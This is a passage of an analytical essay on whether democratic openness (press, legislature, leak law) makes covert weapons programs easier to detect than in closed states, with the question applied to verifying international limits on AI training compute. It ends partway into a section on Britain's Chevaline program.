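# Regime Type and the Capacity to Conceal Covert Weapons Programs

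## The terms and the argument

A covert program is weapons work that a government hides because an agreement forbids it or because discovery would provoke a response, such as sanctions or an air strike. Governments have run covert nuclear, chemical and biological programs, and they could do the same with artificial intelligence (AI) if states agreed to limit it. How long such a program stays secret depends partly on the weapon, since a uranium enrichment plant is harder to disguise than a fermenter. Many officials and scholars have held that it also depends on the political system. A government that faces a free press, an elected legislature and independent courts should find a large secret harder to keep than one that faces none of these. If that is right, an arms agreement between a democracy and a dictatorship binds the democracy more tightly, even when the text is the same for both.

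### Regime type and openness

Regime type means how a country chooses its rulers and what constrains them. In a democracy, voters can remove the government in competitive elections. In a party-based autocracy, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, senior party members can check the leader and occasionally depose him, as they did Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In a personalist autocracy, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, one man controls the security services and appointments, and colleagues who object take a great risk.

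Openness, meaning how easily information about the government gets out, is separate from whether a state is a democracy. Democracies are usually more open than autocracies, so people tend to treat the two ideas as one, but the exceptions matter for weapons secrets in particular. Israel is a democracy whose journalists must by law submit security-related articles to a military censor before publication, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) in *Under the radar, Israel steps up censorship and suppression of independent reporting* (2025). The United States had an Office of Censorship from December 1941, and its code for newspapers and radio stations kept the weather out of reports on sporting events, according to PBS's *Reporting America at War*.

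Nuclear-armed states also differ in how much they disclose in peacetime. Schaper (2004), in *Looking for a demarcation between nuclear transparency and nuclear secrecy*, compared what several of them publish about warheads, fissile material and testing, and found the United States by far the most open. Some of the motives for secrecy she lists have little to do with regime type. States may want to avoid helping other countries build a bomb, ensure their arsenal would survive an attack, or gain status, or they may keep secrets out of habit. Other motives, such as hiding mismanagement or avoiding scrutiny, are easier to act on where democratic control is weak.

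*Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) observes that democracies publish substantially more economic data on average but that autocracies vary widely, and it offers a model to explain this variation. A leader chooses a level of disclosure, d. Published data help citizens learn that others share their discontent, so the probability that protest brings down the regime, p(d), rises with d. If rivals inside the regime depose the leader, that probability jumps to ωp(d), where ω is greater than 1, because a split at the top encourages protesters. Disclosure therefore makes a coup more dangerous for the plotters. This gives a leader who fears his colleagues a reason to publish, even though doing so raises the risk from protest. Consistent with the model, personalist and long-entrenched rulers, who have little to fear from their colleagues, are the least likely to disclose.

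This evidence is about economic statistics, and a state can publish its growth rate while hiding a germ-weapons laboratory. Still, it suggests that dictatorships differ in how secretive they are.

### How a secret gets out

An insider is anyone who knows enough about a covert program to reveal it. That includes the scientists and may also include an accountant or the electrician who wired the building. Four common words for people who reveal secrets, or for the act of revealing them, are loosely used as if they meant the same thing.

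A leak is an unauthorized disclosure to the press or public, whatever its motive. In 1984 Samuel Morison, a US naval intelligence analyst, gave the magazine Jane's Defence Weekly secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to an authority, an inspector or the public. In 2004 the American soldier Joseph Darby gave army investigators photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib. A defector leaves for another state and tells its government what he or she knows. The microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik fled to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program. A spy stays in place and passes secrets to a foreign government, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did from inside the American atomic bomb project. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, defines espionage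 as the collection of secret information from foreign agents, so the spy in this sense is the agent, and the intelligence officer collects the information.

The categories overlap, because a whistleblower who goes to a newspaper without permission is also a leaker. Who receives the information matters most for an arms agreement. A newspaper story reaches everyone, including the rival. A defector or a spy informs one foreign government and perhaps nobody else. A whistleblower who goes to an inspector inside their own government may inform no one abroad.

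Rival governments also gather their own evidence. Human intelligence is information from people, including spies, defectors and informants. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and intercepted communications. Either can contribute to detection, the point at which a rival government has evidence strong enough to act on. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed in a 1985 study of verification that establishing a violation usually takes far more than a satellite photograph of a prohibited object, because the judgment is also political and psychological.

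Public exposure is different from detection by a rival government, and either can happen without the other. A newspaper can print an accurate story that the rival government dismisses as rumor, and a government can detect a violation and keep quiet. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an article in the American Journal of Political Science, argues that states often want to reveal what they know about other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. The public record therefore undercounts detections, which makes it hard to measure how often closed states get caught.

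Detection probability is the chance that the rival detects a violation before the violator benefits from it. If the rival learns of a secret arsenal only after the violator has finished building it, the rival has a grievance but can no longer prevent the violation.

### The Cold War complaint

The argument about regimes and secrecy developed during disputes over inspection between the United States and the Soviet Union. American negotiators wanted inspection in place before anyone disarmed. Soviet negotiators wanted disarmament first, and regarded inspection without it as espionage. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, delivered on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower (1955) proposed a way around the impasse that became known as Open Skies. Each country would give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory.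 He acknowledged that, as far as Washington knew, nobody had found an inspection method that could make certain nuclear weapons had been eliminated, or an accounting method that could establish a state's true military spending.

The Open Skies exchange was symmetrical only on paper. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces in 1955 but lacked accurate target data, which the flights would have supplied. Moscow refused, but not mainly for the sake of secrecy. Two months earlier, Soviet diplomats had offered international control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields in the first stage of disarmament. Washington welcomed the offer, broke off the talks and then withdrew its own earlier positions. Many observers believe Washington expected Moscow to refuse Open Skies.

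By 1961 the complaint was about the press as well as inspection. A week after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, Kennedy (1961), in *The President and the Press*, told American newspaper publishers that the nation's enemies boasted of learning from newspapers what they would otherwise have hired agents to steal. He said of the Soviet system, "No expenditure is questioned, no rumor is printed". He was asking editors for restraint, so he had reason to draw the contrast sharply.

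Dewey (1987) argued in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that Moscow could check American compliance by following the US media, public debate and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) made the same complaint about China and AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They write that during the Cold War, America's own institutions "precluded any form of cheating" while its opponents cheated.

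These statements come from advocates, which is a reason for some caution. SIPRI points out that officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons often attack it as unverifiable. An argument that is convenient for its users can still be sound, so this one is worth stating carefully.

### The argument in five premises

Stripped of its Cold War setting, the argument runs as follows.

1. A large covert program needs many insiders, a great deal of money and sites that outsiders can see.
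2. A free press, a legislature and legal protection for people who disclose wrongdoing give information about these more ways out.
3. What gets out reaches the rival government.
4. Closed states have no equivalent channel.
5. Satellites, spies and inspections do not make up the difference.

Therefore the same violation is less likely to be detected in a closed state, and so has a lower expected cost there.

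The last step depends on the expected loss from a violation, which is the probability of detection multiplied by what the state loses if its rival catches it. A lower probability means a lower expected loss only if being caught is about as damaging for both states, or at least not much worse for the closed one. The argument's defenders tend to blur the two factors. Dewey complained that Moscow faced almost no penalty for its treaty violations, and Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, which brought it no serious consequences. But other governments knew about those violations and failed to enforce the treaties. Such cases are a reason to worry about arms control, but they are not evidence that closed states hide violations well.

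Premise 1 applies to both kinds of state, but it fits a nuclear program better than a biological one, which a government can run with fewer people in ordinary-looking laboratories. In a 1976 passage quoted by SIPRI, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency conceded that the ban on biological weapons was hard to verify, "particularly in countries with relatively closed societies". It accepted the treaty anyway because it doubted the weapons were of much use.

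Premises 2 and 3 should be supported by cases in which journalists, legislators or insiders exposed a hidden program early enough to matter. The large amount an open state publishes about its declared weapons is weak evidence that it could not hide an undeclared one. SIPRI describes a "veritable glut" of American military information in budget documents, hearings, trade journals and leaks, compared with almost nothing in open Soviet sources. Much of the American material was inaccurate or politically inspired, but as a whole it gave Soviet intelligence a far fuller picture than US analysts could assemble from Soviet publications. However, it mostly concerned forces that the United States admitted to having, and a covert program does not appear in the defense secretary's annual report.

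Premise 4 is true if "equivalent" means a newspaper that can publish what an official would rather suppress. Kennedy made the stronger claim that no secret is revealed in the Soviet system, but Pasechnik's defection shows that this was too strong. People do reveal closed states' secrets, but how often and how late they do so remains an open question.

Most of the serious disagreement is about the remaining premise, premise 5. Dewey argued that the Soviet Union could hide mobile missiles from satellites by parking them in sheds, and that inspectors at a known factory would learn little about a secret one elsewhere. His best example was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. It went undetected for about 18 months because US intelligence did not know to look there. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, disagreed, saying that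 over thirty years American intelligence had managed to penetrate the secrecy around Soviet weapons and forces. SIPRI sided with Colby and judged the difficulty of gathering intelligence in a closed society to be mainly technical and probably manageable.

Both sides can cite the radar as evidence. A closed state hid a very large structure for a year and a half. But the United States found it, and the Soviet Union tore it down without ever bringing it into operation, so by the definition above it was detected in good time. The radar was also easier for satellites to spot than a laboratory inside an existing building would be, because it was very large and stood in the open.

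### What AI training is, and why states might limit it

Today's widely used AI models are very large collections of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. Computers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, change the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Developers call the computing power used for this "compute" and often measure it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a specialized data center chip. One H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need roughly seven megawatts before cooling, about as much as several thousand homes. Training also requires a building with heavy electrical and cooling equipment, researchers to design the training, engineers to keep it running, and technicians to replace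 what breaks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes thousands of AI chips running for several months as the scale at which international rules would apply.

States might want such rules because advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or could escape human control. A state that held back alone would risk falling behind its rivals, so Baker and colleagues expect restraint only where each side can check the other's compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement that states might sign. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Under the draft, a training run is a violation if it is unmonitored, exceeds a set threshold, or uses forbidden methods of spreading the work over many sites. A government could break such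 rules by misusing a known data center or building a secret one.

Dodge and Hochberg think verification is hopeless, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change an inspector could see. This is a good objection to rules about what people do with AI. It has less force against a limit on training compute, since chips and power lines are physical, though Dodge and Hochberg reject ceilings on these too. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware that engineers have yet to build or test thoroughly, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

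The layers of verification that rely on people could be ready soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests finding covert projects through the human and signals intelligence that agencies have used against secret weapons programs. An AI agreement signed in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on insiders who are willing and able to talk, and a government has more control over whether insiders talk than over what a satellite can photograph.

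## Press freedom and leaks

Kennedy and Dewey were mostly thinking of the press when they complained about American openness, and American newspapers do print many secrets. But most leaks, like most official publications, concern things already widely known in outline, so the number of leaks in Washington is a poor guide to whether a covert program would be exposed.

### From a source to the front page

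A leak requires someone who knows about the program to talk to a reporter. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a law review article on how the US government handles leaks, cites a list of motives from the scholar Stephen Hess. People may leak out of vanity or a grudge, or to please a reporter, help or sink a policy, test public reaction to an idea, or expose abuse, among other reasons. Senior officials do most of the leaking. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42 percent of the senior officials who replied said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press, and the researchers suspected that the true share was higher. But the survey did not cover classified information specifically, and the most common reasons given were to correct a false story, draw attention to a policy or build support for one.

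The reporter then has to verify the story. A single source may know only part of it or have a personal motive for leaking, so the reporter asks other officials to confirm or correct each piece. Some stories that appear to come from one leaker actually combine several conversations and public documents. Verification is harder with a small, closely guarded program, because there are few people to ask and most of them know only their own part.

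Reporters normally ask the government for comment, which warns officials that a story is coming. Officials may then ask the editor to drop it, delay it or leave out details. News organizations have often agreed to delays and omissions, according to Pozen. But editors also have reasons to publish. A competitor may print a story that they delay, and most journalists do not think that publishing classified information is wrong in itself.

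### What the law can stop

If an editor refuses a request to withhold a story, the American government has little legal power to prevent publication. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst for a defense contractor, gave the New York Times the Pentagon Papers, a 7,000-page classified study of decisions about the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration sued to stop the newspaper from printing excerpts. In New York Times v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the administration, holding that it had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban before publication. Justice Potter Stewart, who took a middle position on the Court, would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

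A judge could more easily find such damage in publishing a bomb design than in reporting that a program exists. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

The law is less clear on whether the government can punish a newspaper after it publishes. At least five justices in 1971 suggested that a prosecution might have to meet a lower standard, and the Espionage Act of 1917 seems on its face to cover journalists. Pozen found that in the half century before 2013, the government had not prosecuted any member of the media for publishing or possessing leaked information. The closest case since then is that of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose classified documents. People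 still disagree about whether he is a journalist.

Sources have far less protection. Almost any deliberate leak of classified information breaks at least one federal law, and Pozen found no court that had accepted the defense that the government should not have classified the material. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures to inspectors and congressional committees but none to the press. No federal law lets reporters keep a source's name from a court. About two dozen reporters have gone to jail for refusing to name a source, usually for a short time. Judith Miller of the New York Times spent 85 days in jail over a leak about a CIA officer.

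Americans usually contrast their country with Britain, which passed its first Official Secrets Act in 1889. The 1989 Act, which now governs leaks, makes it a crime for officials to disclose many kinds of information about defense, intelligence and foreign relations. Its wording also covers journalists, and it has no public-interest defense. The British government can get a court order against publication somewhat more easily than the American government can. A government committee also issues a standing request that editors keep certain military and intelligence matters out of their stories, and editors usually comply.

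Pozen nevertheless thinks the two systems have grown alike in practice. Britain prosecuted twelve people for leaks under the 1989 Act in its first two decades or so. That is close to the American number, though Britain's rate of prosecution is higher because it has about a fifth of America's population. Only one of the twelve was a journalist, and his case never reached trial. Juries do not always convict, either. In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents that contradicted the official account of an episode in the Falklands War. British officials still leak a good deal, and a committee that studied leaks found that most came from ministers and their advisers.

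### Leaks that governments find useful

American law on leaks is severe, but Pozen counts only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media between 1917 and 2013, eight of them under Barack Obama. Even among the leaks that intelligence agencies reported to the Justice Department or that officials documented publicly, fewer than 0.3 percent led to an indictment.

Pozen thinks the usual reasons given for the rarity of leak prosecutions, that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial would expose more secrets, only partly explain it. From 2005 to 2009 the FBI investigated 26 leaks referred by the intelligence agencies and identified suspects in 14 of them. Since 1980 a federal law has helped prosecutors protect classified evidence at trial. Most departments also hardly ever ask for an investigation. When Pozen requested records, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the inspectors general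 of the Energy and State departments found no sign that they had ever referred a media leak to prosecutors.

Pozen himself argues that leaks are useful to the people in charge. A White House often plants unattributed stories to release information without officially endorsing it. If the government punished every real leak, readers would know that any unattributed secret in the newspapers was a plant, and plants would lose their credibility. Tolerating some real leaks keeps readers unsure which stories are plants. Pozen uses the term "pleaks" for the many disclosures between plants and leaks, in which an official neither has clear permission to talk nor is clearly disobeying orders. Leaks also help agencies learn what other agencies are doing, and they placate members of Congress and journalists who would otherwise press harder for openness.

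In a reply to Pozen, the political theorist Sagar (2013) argues that the executive branch has been unable as well as unwilling to stop leaks, because law, technology and strong public feeling constrain elected leaders. If so, a president who badly wanted to keep a covert program out of the newspapers might fail. Pozen's account implies instead that the government tolerates the leaks it can live with, and could protect the secrets it really wants to keep much better than its overall record of leaks suggests.

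Some of Pozen's evidence supports this second reading. He interviewed roughly two dozen current and former officials, mainly lawyers, and several told him that even habitual leakers will not reveal intelligence sources and methods or the details of operations. Prosecutors have concentrated on junior and middle-ranking people who approached reporters on their own. An insider who wanted to expose a covert weapons program would probably fit that description.

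But informal rules restrain only people who want to stay in good standing. The most famous leaks in modern American history came from Ellsberg, the soldier Chelsea Manning and the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, none of whom was trying to stay in good standing in Washington. Pozen also hypothesizes that harsher enforcement could backfire, because officials who feel distrusted may stop feeling responsible for the secrets they hold. His evidence comes mostly from research on children and taxpayers.

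Routine leaks are therefore the wrong ones to count. A covert program would be exposed by a disaffected insider, or by officials who had lost an argument within the government over whether it was legal. The best American example of a leak about forbidden weapons followed such an argument.

### The biodefense projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times ran a long report on secret American research into germ weapons. In it, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, described three projects. (The first of the three reporters was the Judith Miller who later went to jail.)

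Clear Vision was a CIA project that began in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet bomblets, small bombs that release germs in a fine mist. Its spies tried and failed to get one, so the agency built a replica. Battelle, a military contractor, ran two sets of tests to see how the device spread its contents under different atmospheric conditions. The tests used harmless substances in place of germs, and intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts it needed to work as a weapon.

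Meanwhile, Pentagon specialists were building a germ factory in the Nevada desert with equipment that anyone could buy. The article did not give the project's name, Bacchus. The project showed how easily a terrorist group or a hostile state could build a plant to produce pounds of deadly germs. This team also used harmless substitutes.

Project Jefferson was the Defense Intelligence Agency's broader effort to track the dangers of germ weapons. Russian scientists had added genes from another bacterium to anthrax, and the new strain had resisted Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The United States asked for a sample but never received one. In 2001 the Pentagon planned to make the strain and test whether it could defeat the vaccine American soldiers were already receiving. The White House had not given final approval when the article appeared.

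The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows states to keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Its separate ban on weapons and equipment designed to use germs in war has no exception for defensive work. CIA lawyers and a review led by a White House lawyer concluded that the bomblet was legal because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Officials debated the question again after the tests without reaching consensus. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, judged the research "foolish, but not illegal" and thought the government should have done it openly. Some officials conceded that Washington would have protested loudly if a suspect country had run all three projects.

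Clear Vision had stayed out of the newspapers for about four years, partly because few people knew the full extent of the work. Former officials said that the Pentagon did not tell the White House about its factory and that nobody briefed President Clinton on the projects. The CIA's spokesman said his agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the congressional oversight committees on its own work. The reporters' sources were mostly unnamed officials from the Clinton and Bush administrations, including some who defended the research and some who worried about it. Miller and her colleagues published a book on germ weapons soon after the article, so they had probably known about the projects for months. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research on the day the article appeared and called it purely defensive.

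This is good evidence that the American press can expose small, secret weapons research to any foreign government, but weaker evidence that it would expose a violation in time. By September 2001 the CIA had finished its tests and closed Clear Vision, and the Nevada factory was also finished. Only the anthrax strain was still being planned. If the two completed projects had been meant to teach the government how to make germ weapons, a rival would have found out after the government had learned what it wanted. Building an arsenal would have taken longer, giving reporters more time to discover it.

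The officials involved also had legal opinions supporting their work, which makes it hard to extend the case to a deliberate violation. People may speak more freely about work they believe they can defend, but a clear breach of the treaty would give opponents inside the government a stronger reason to contact a reporter.

According to the article, officials said the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement to add declarations and inspections to the treaty. Inspectors would probably have had access to the Battelle laboratory in Ohio that was to make the new anthrax. An open state may therefore reject inspections to protect secrets that a newspaper later reveals.

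The 2001 disclosures of secret U.S. biological weapons research had few consequences for the United States. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that other governments had said little about them. The attacks of 11 September, which came a week after the disclosures, were probably part of the reason.

### Stories that editors held back

The Times took longer to publish its next major secret. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to monitor international calls and emails of some people inside the United States without warrants. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, revealed the program to the Times. By late 2004 the reporters James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had a story. The White House asked the paper not to run it, arguing that it would alert terrorists, and the editors held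 it for about a year, during which Bush won re-election. They published it in December 2005, when Risen was about to reveal the program in a book, but left out some details.

The wiretapping had gone on for about four years by then, so the editors' decision accounted for roughly a quarter of the time it stayed secret. The Justice Department identified Tamm fairly quickly but never charged him. Pozen takes this as a signal that officials will not prosecute people who reveal conduct the public widely believes to be illegal, though they may still lose their jobs.

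Editors have also helped keep secrets from rival governments. In early 1975 William Colby, then director of the CIA, persuaded several news organizations to hold a story about the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. They held it until March, when the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it. Such a request works only as long as every outlet with the story agrees to it. Editors agree more readily in wartime, and during the Second World War the US government asked them to keep atomic research out of print.

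A government that was breaking an arms agreement could also ask editors to hold a story, perhaps by telling them that the other side was cheating too. This would be risky, because officials would more or less have to confirm the violation to ask for silence. Still, the Times waited a year to report on a program that many lawyers thought illegal. In all the known cases somebody eventually published, so nobody outside the newsrooms can say how many stories editors have held back for good.

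### Press freedom in 2026

Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026) ranks the United States 64th of 180 countries for press freedom, down seven places in a year. China is 178th, ahead of only North Korea and Eritrea. It also detains more journalists than any other country, with 121 media workers held according to InPublishing, a trade publication that covered the index.

The ranking combines political, legal, economic, social and security conditions, so a fall in rank doesn't necessarily mean fewer leaks. Reporters Without Borders attributes the American decline partly to President Trump's repeated attacks on the press and the detention and deportation of a Salvadoran journalist. It also cites deep cuts to US international broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia. Those cuts probably reduce what the world learns about China more than what it learns about the United States.

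The restrictions at the Pentagon bear more directly on weapons secrets. In October 2025 the department told reporters to acknowledge new rules in writing. The rules let it treat journalists as security risks for seeking information that officials had not cleared for release. Nearly all the large news organizations refused and handed in their building passes. By December the department had a replacement press corps of over two dozen, and officials gave them more than 150 one-on-one interviews, according to the U.S. Department of War's *War Department Welcomes New Pentagon Press Corps* (2025).

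Journalists' access shrank further in 2026. In June the department declared its press office a classified space and closed it to journalists (ABC News, *Pentagon bars journalists from press office, saying it's become a 'classified space'*, 2026). It had also begun requiring journalists to have an escort everywhere in the building. A judge halted that rule on 30 June (Bryant, *Pete Hegseth's Press Escort Policy at Pentagon Halted by Judge*, 2026), but two weeks later an appeals court let it stand for the time being and agreed to hear the full appeal quickly (Singh, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*, 2026). In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held his first news briefing in six months. Before it began, a security agent warned reporters that he would have them physically removed if they did not behave with decorum, according to a Washington Post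 story quoted in Political Wire (*Hegseth’s Security Threatens Journalists with Removal*, 2026).

The government has also put more pressure on reporters' sources, a trend that began before Trump. The Obama administration prosecuted more leakers than all its predecessors combined, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2017). In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone and computers. They were investigating a government contractor charged with unlawfully keeping classified material. American investigators very rarely search a reporter's home in such a case.

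All this probably makes a covert American program somewhat less likely to leak. The Pentagon's rules matter least for the original disclosure, since hardly anyone would reveal a forbidden weapons program in a Pentagon corridor. The 2001 report drew on officials from several agencies and on people who had left government. The rules do more to hinder reporters from confirming a story with a second and third official, because experienced defense correspondents no longer meet those officials every day.

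The seizure of a reporter's phone is more serious. It can expose every source who has ever used that number, including people with no connection to the case, and insiders have to weigh that risk before talking. The backlash that Pozen suspects could offset this deterrent, and the correspondents who gave up their passes still cover the Pentagon from outside. Nobody has measured the net effect. But Clear Vision and the wiretapping program each stayed out of the newspapers for about four years when conditions for the press were easier, so an American government that broke an agreement today might keep it secret for longer. In China, the authorities would not let a newspaper print the story.

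## Legislative oversight and public money

A legislature can demand documents, put officials under oath and cut off a program's money, so unlike a newspaper, it does not have to wait for a source to come forward. Premise 2 relies on these powers to expose a large covert program. They work reasonably well on ordinary spending, but most members cannot use them on the most secret weapons work, and legislatures have sometimes learned of such work only years after it began.

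### How a legislature could find a covert program

A democratic government cannot lawfully spend money that the legislature has not voted. Officials who run a covert program therefore have to request its funding under another name or hide it under a broad heading. Auditors later check where the money went. In Britain the Comptroller and Auditor General does this for the House of Commons, and the Public Accounts Committee questions departments about the results. Robert Sheldon, then the committee's chairman, described the work in a parliamentary debate (Hansard 1984). The basic audit confirmed that money had gone to the purposes Parliament intended. A 1983 act also made it easier for auditors to ask whether a project was worth what it cost. A covert program is more likely to be exposed by this check than by the basic audit, because a laboratory secretly making weapons may have little to show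 for its official budget.

Committees can also call witnesses. The Senate committee that investigated the CIA in 1975, under Senator Frank Church, questioned nearly 100 people about assassination plots alone. Officials worried about a program can approach a committee themselves, and some have legal protection when they do. But auditors and senators usually have to know that a program exists before they can ask about it, and governments can lawfully keep most of them from knowing.

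### Programs that few members may know about

The U.S. Congress funds secret work every year. The details are in classified annexes to budget bills. Members can read these annexes in secure rooms but may not discuss them in public. The government publishes little more than annual totals for intelligence spending.

The most sensitive military work takes place in special access programs, which people can enter only with specific approval from officials as well as the usual security clearance. Under Title 10, section 119 of the U.S. Code, the defense secretary must report to the congressional defense committees each year on the total requested for these programs and, for each one, give a brief description, its milestones, its cost so far and its expected cost. A separate annual report must justify each new program. A note to the section lists both reports for termination at the end of 2021.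 The section also bars a program from starting until 30 days after the committees have received notice of it, and the note does not list that rule for termination.

The secretary may omit information from the reports, case by case, after deciding that including it would harm national security. Such programs are called "waived". The secretary must then give the omitted information and the reasons for the waiver to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. The statute counts six panels as defense committees: in each chamber, Armed Services, Appropriations and the defense subcommittee of Appropriations. At most 12 of the 535 members of Congress therefore learn the details.

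The waiver does not cover the 30-day notice, but the section does not specify how much the notice must contain. A looser parallel rule in the U.S. Code allows the administrator of the agency that builds American nuclear weapons to waive both the notice and the waiting period, and to inform only the same few members.

Some of the 12 belong to the party out of power and would have a political motive to object to a treaty violation. They could try to block the money, or they could reveal the program in Congress, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers into the record. Very few members have done the same. According to the CIA, the congressional oversight committees had heard about its replica germ bomblet, but the public learned of it from the New York Times.

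A member who learns a secret this way will also find it hard to judge. The Public Accounts Committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024) describes this problem in Britain, where ministers can limit disclosure to a confidential oral briefing for one or two people. Those people cannot ask trusted colleagues for advice, respond with a formal report or follow the project over time as a committee would. All these rules also depend on officials obeying them. A government prepared to break a treaty might also mislead Congress, and section 119 sets no penalty for a secretary who fails to report.

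China's legislature is much weaker. The National People's Congress has the constitutional power to approve the state budget, but its nearly 3,000 delegates meet for only about a week each March and have never rejected one. The defense budget they approve is little more than a single total, about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $245 billion) in 2025, with no list of weapons programs. The military's auditors answer to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and which Xi Jinping chairs. The Pentagon has estimated that China spends 40 to 90 percent more on defense than it announces. The low and high estimates differ by over $100 billion a year, far more than most covert programs would cost, so the published budget is almost useless for finding one.

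An American president who wanted to hide a program would have to worry that one of about a dozen legislators, some of them political opponents, might reveal it, while Xi Jinping has no legislators to worry about. But the American legislators are supposed to keep the secret, and if they do, a rival government learns no more from Congress than from China's National People's Congress.

### The CIA's shellfish toxin

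The best-known case of Congress exposing forbidden weapons began with an order from President Nixon. He renounced biological weapons in November 1969. On 14 February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins (poisons made by living things) and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research. The CIA had a stockpile at Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, where it had worked with a small army unit since 1952. The work had cost the agency about $3 million in total, and by the end it cost some $75,000 a year, mostly to maintain the stockpile.

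The army destroyed most of these materials in 1970, but Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, had the shellfish toxin moved to a CIA storeroom in Washington. William Colby, the agency's director in 1975, relayed Gordon's explanation in testimony printed in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). Gordon said he had made the decision himself, after talking to the project officer, because the toxin was so hard to isolate that destroying it made no sense. He and the project officer agreed that nobody else knew, including their immediate superior.

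Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, and his deputy Thomas Karamessines both recalled clear instructions that the army was to destroy all of the agency's stock. Gordon testified to the Church Committee that nobody had ever told him of such an instruction from either man. In February 1970 he had drafted a memorandum for Karamessines to sign that offered Helms the option of keeping the stockpile at a private laboratory in Baltimore. Karamessines did not sign it, and Helms said he never saw it.

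A tip inside the CIA brought the toxin to light. Colby had repeatedly told his staff to report any past activity that might look questionable. A 1973 survey had missed the toxin, but in late April 1975 an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned the work at Fort Detrick. The agency searched its records and then its storerooms. On 20 May it found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a small, little-used vault. A CIA official told senators that this much shellfish toxin, given by mouth, could kill at least 14,000 people. Colby's staff immediately alerted the White House and the chairmen of the four committees that oversaw the agency. They told the Church Committee in mid-June, which held a public hearing on 16 September.

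The Senate deserves some of the credit for the discovery. It had set up the committee in January, which gave CIA Director Colby good reason to search the agency's past before investigators did. The hearings also revealed to every foreign government what the CIA had kept. But the toxin had been in the vault for more than five years by then, and none of the four oversight committees had discovered it. Senator Walter Mondale complained that the CIA's leaders had learned of it only by chance, and that investigators could find no written order to destroy it. Colby explained that intelligence officers used to write down as little as possible about such matters. Only two or three people in the CIA had access to the Fort Detrick work at any one time.

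This case is hard to generalize to a deliberate violation by a government, because two middle-ranking officers kept the toxin against orders. A government program would need more people and money, so Congress would have more to find. But its staff would be following orders, and their director would not be urging them to come forward. It is also doubtful that keeping the toxin breached the treaty. Church spoke of a solemn international commitment, but the Biological Weapons Convention came into force only in March 1975 and gave states nine months to destroy their stocks.

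### Chevaline

Britain's Parliament did worse with a program that cost hundreds of times more. In the early 1970s, British governments worried that Soviet missile defenses might stop the Polaris missiles on Britain's submarines. They began an upgrade, code-named Chevaline, that gave each missile decoys and similar aids and a payload that could maneuver in space. Chevaline is a good test of whether a democratic legislature notices a very large weapons project that ministers want to hide, although no agreement forbade it.

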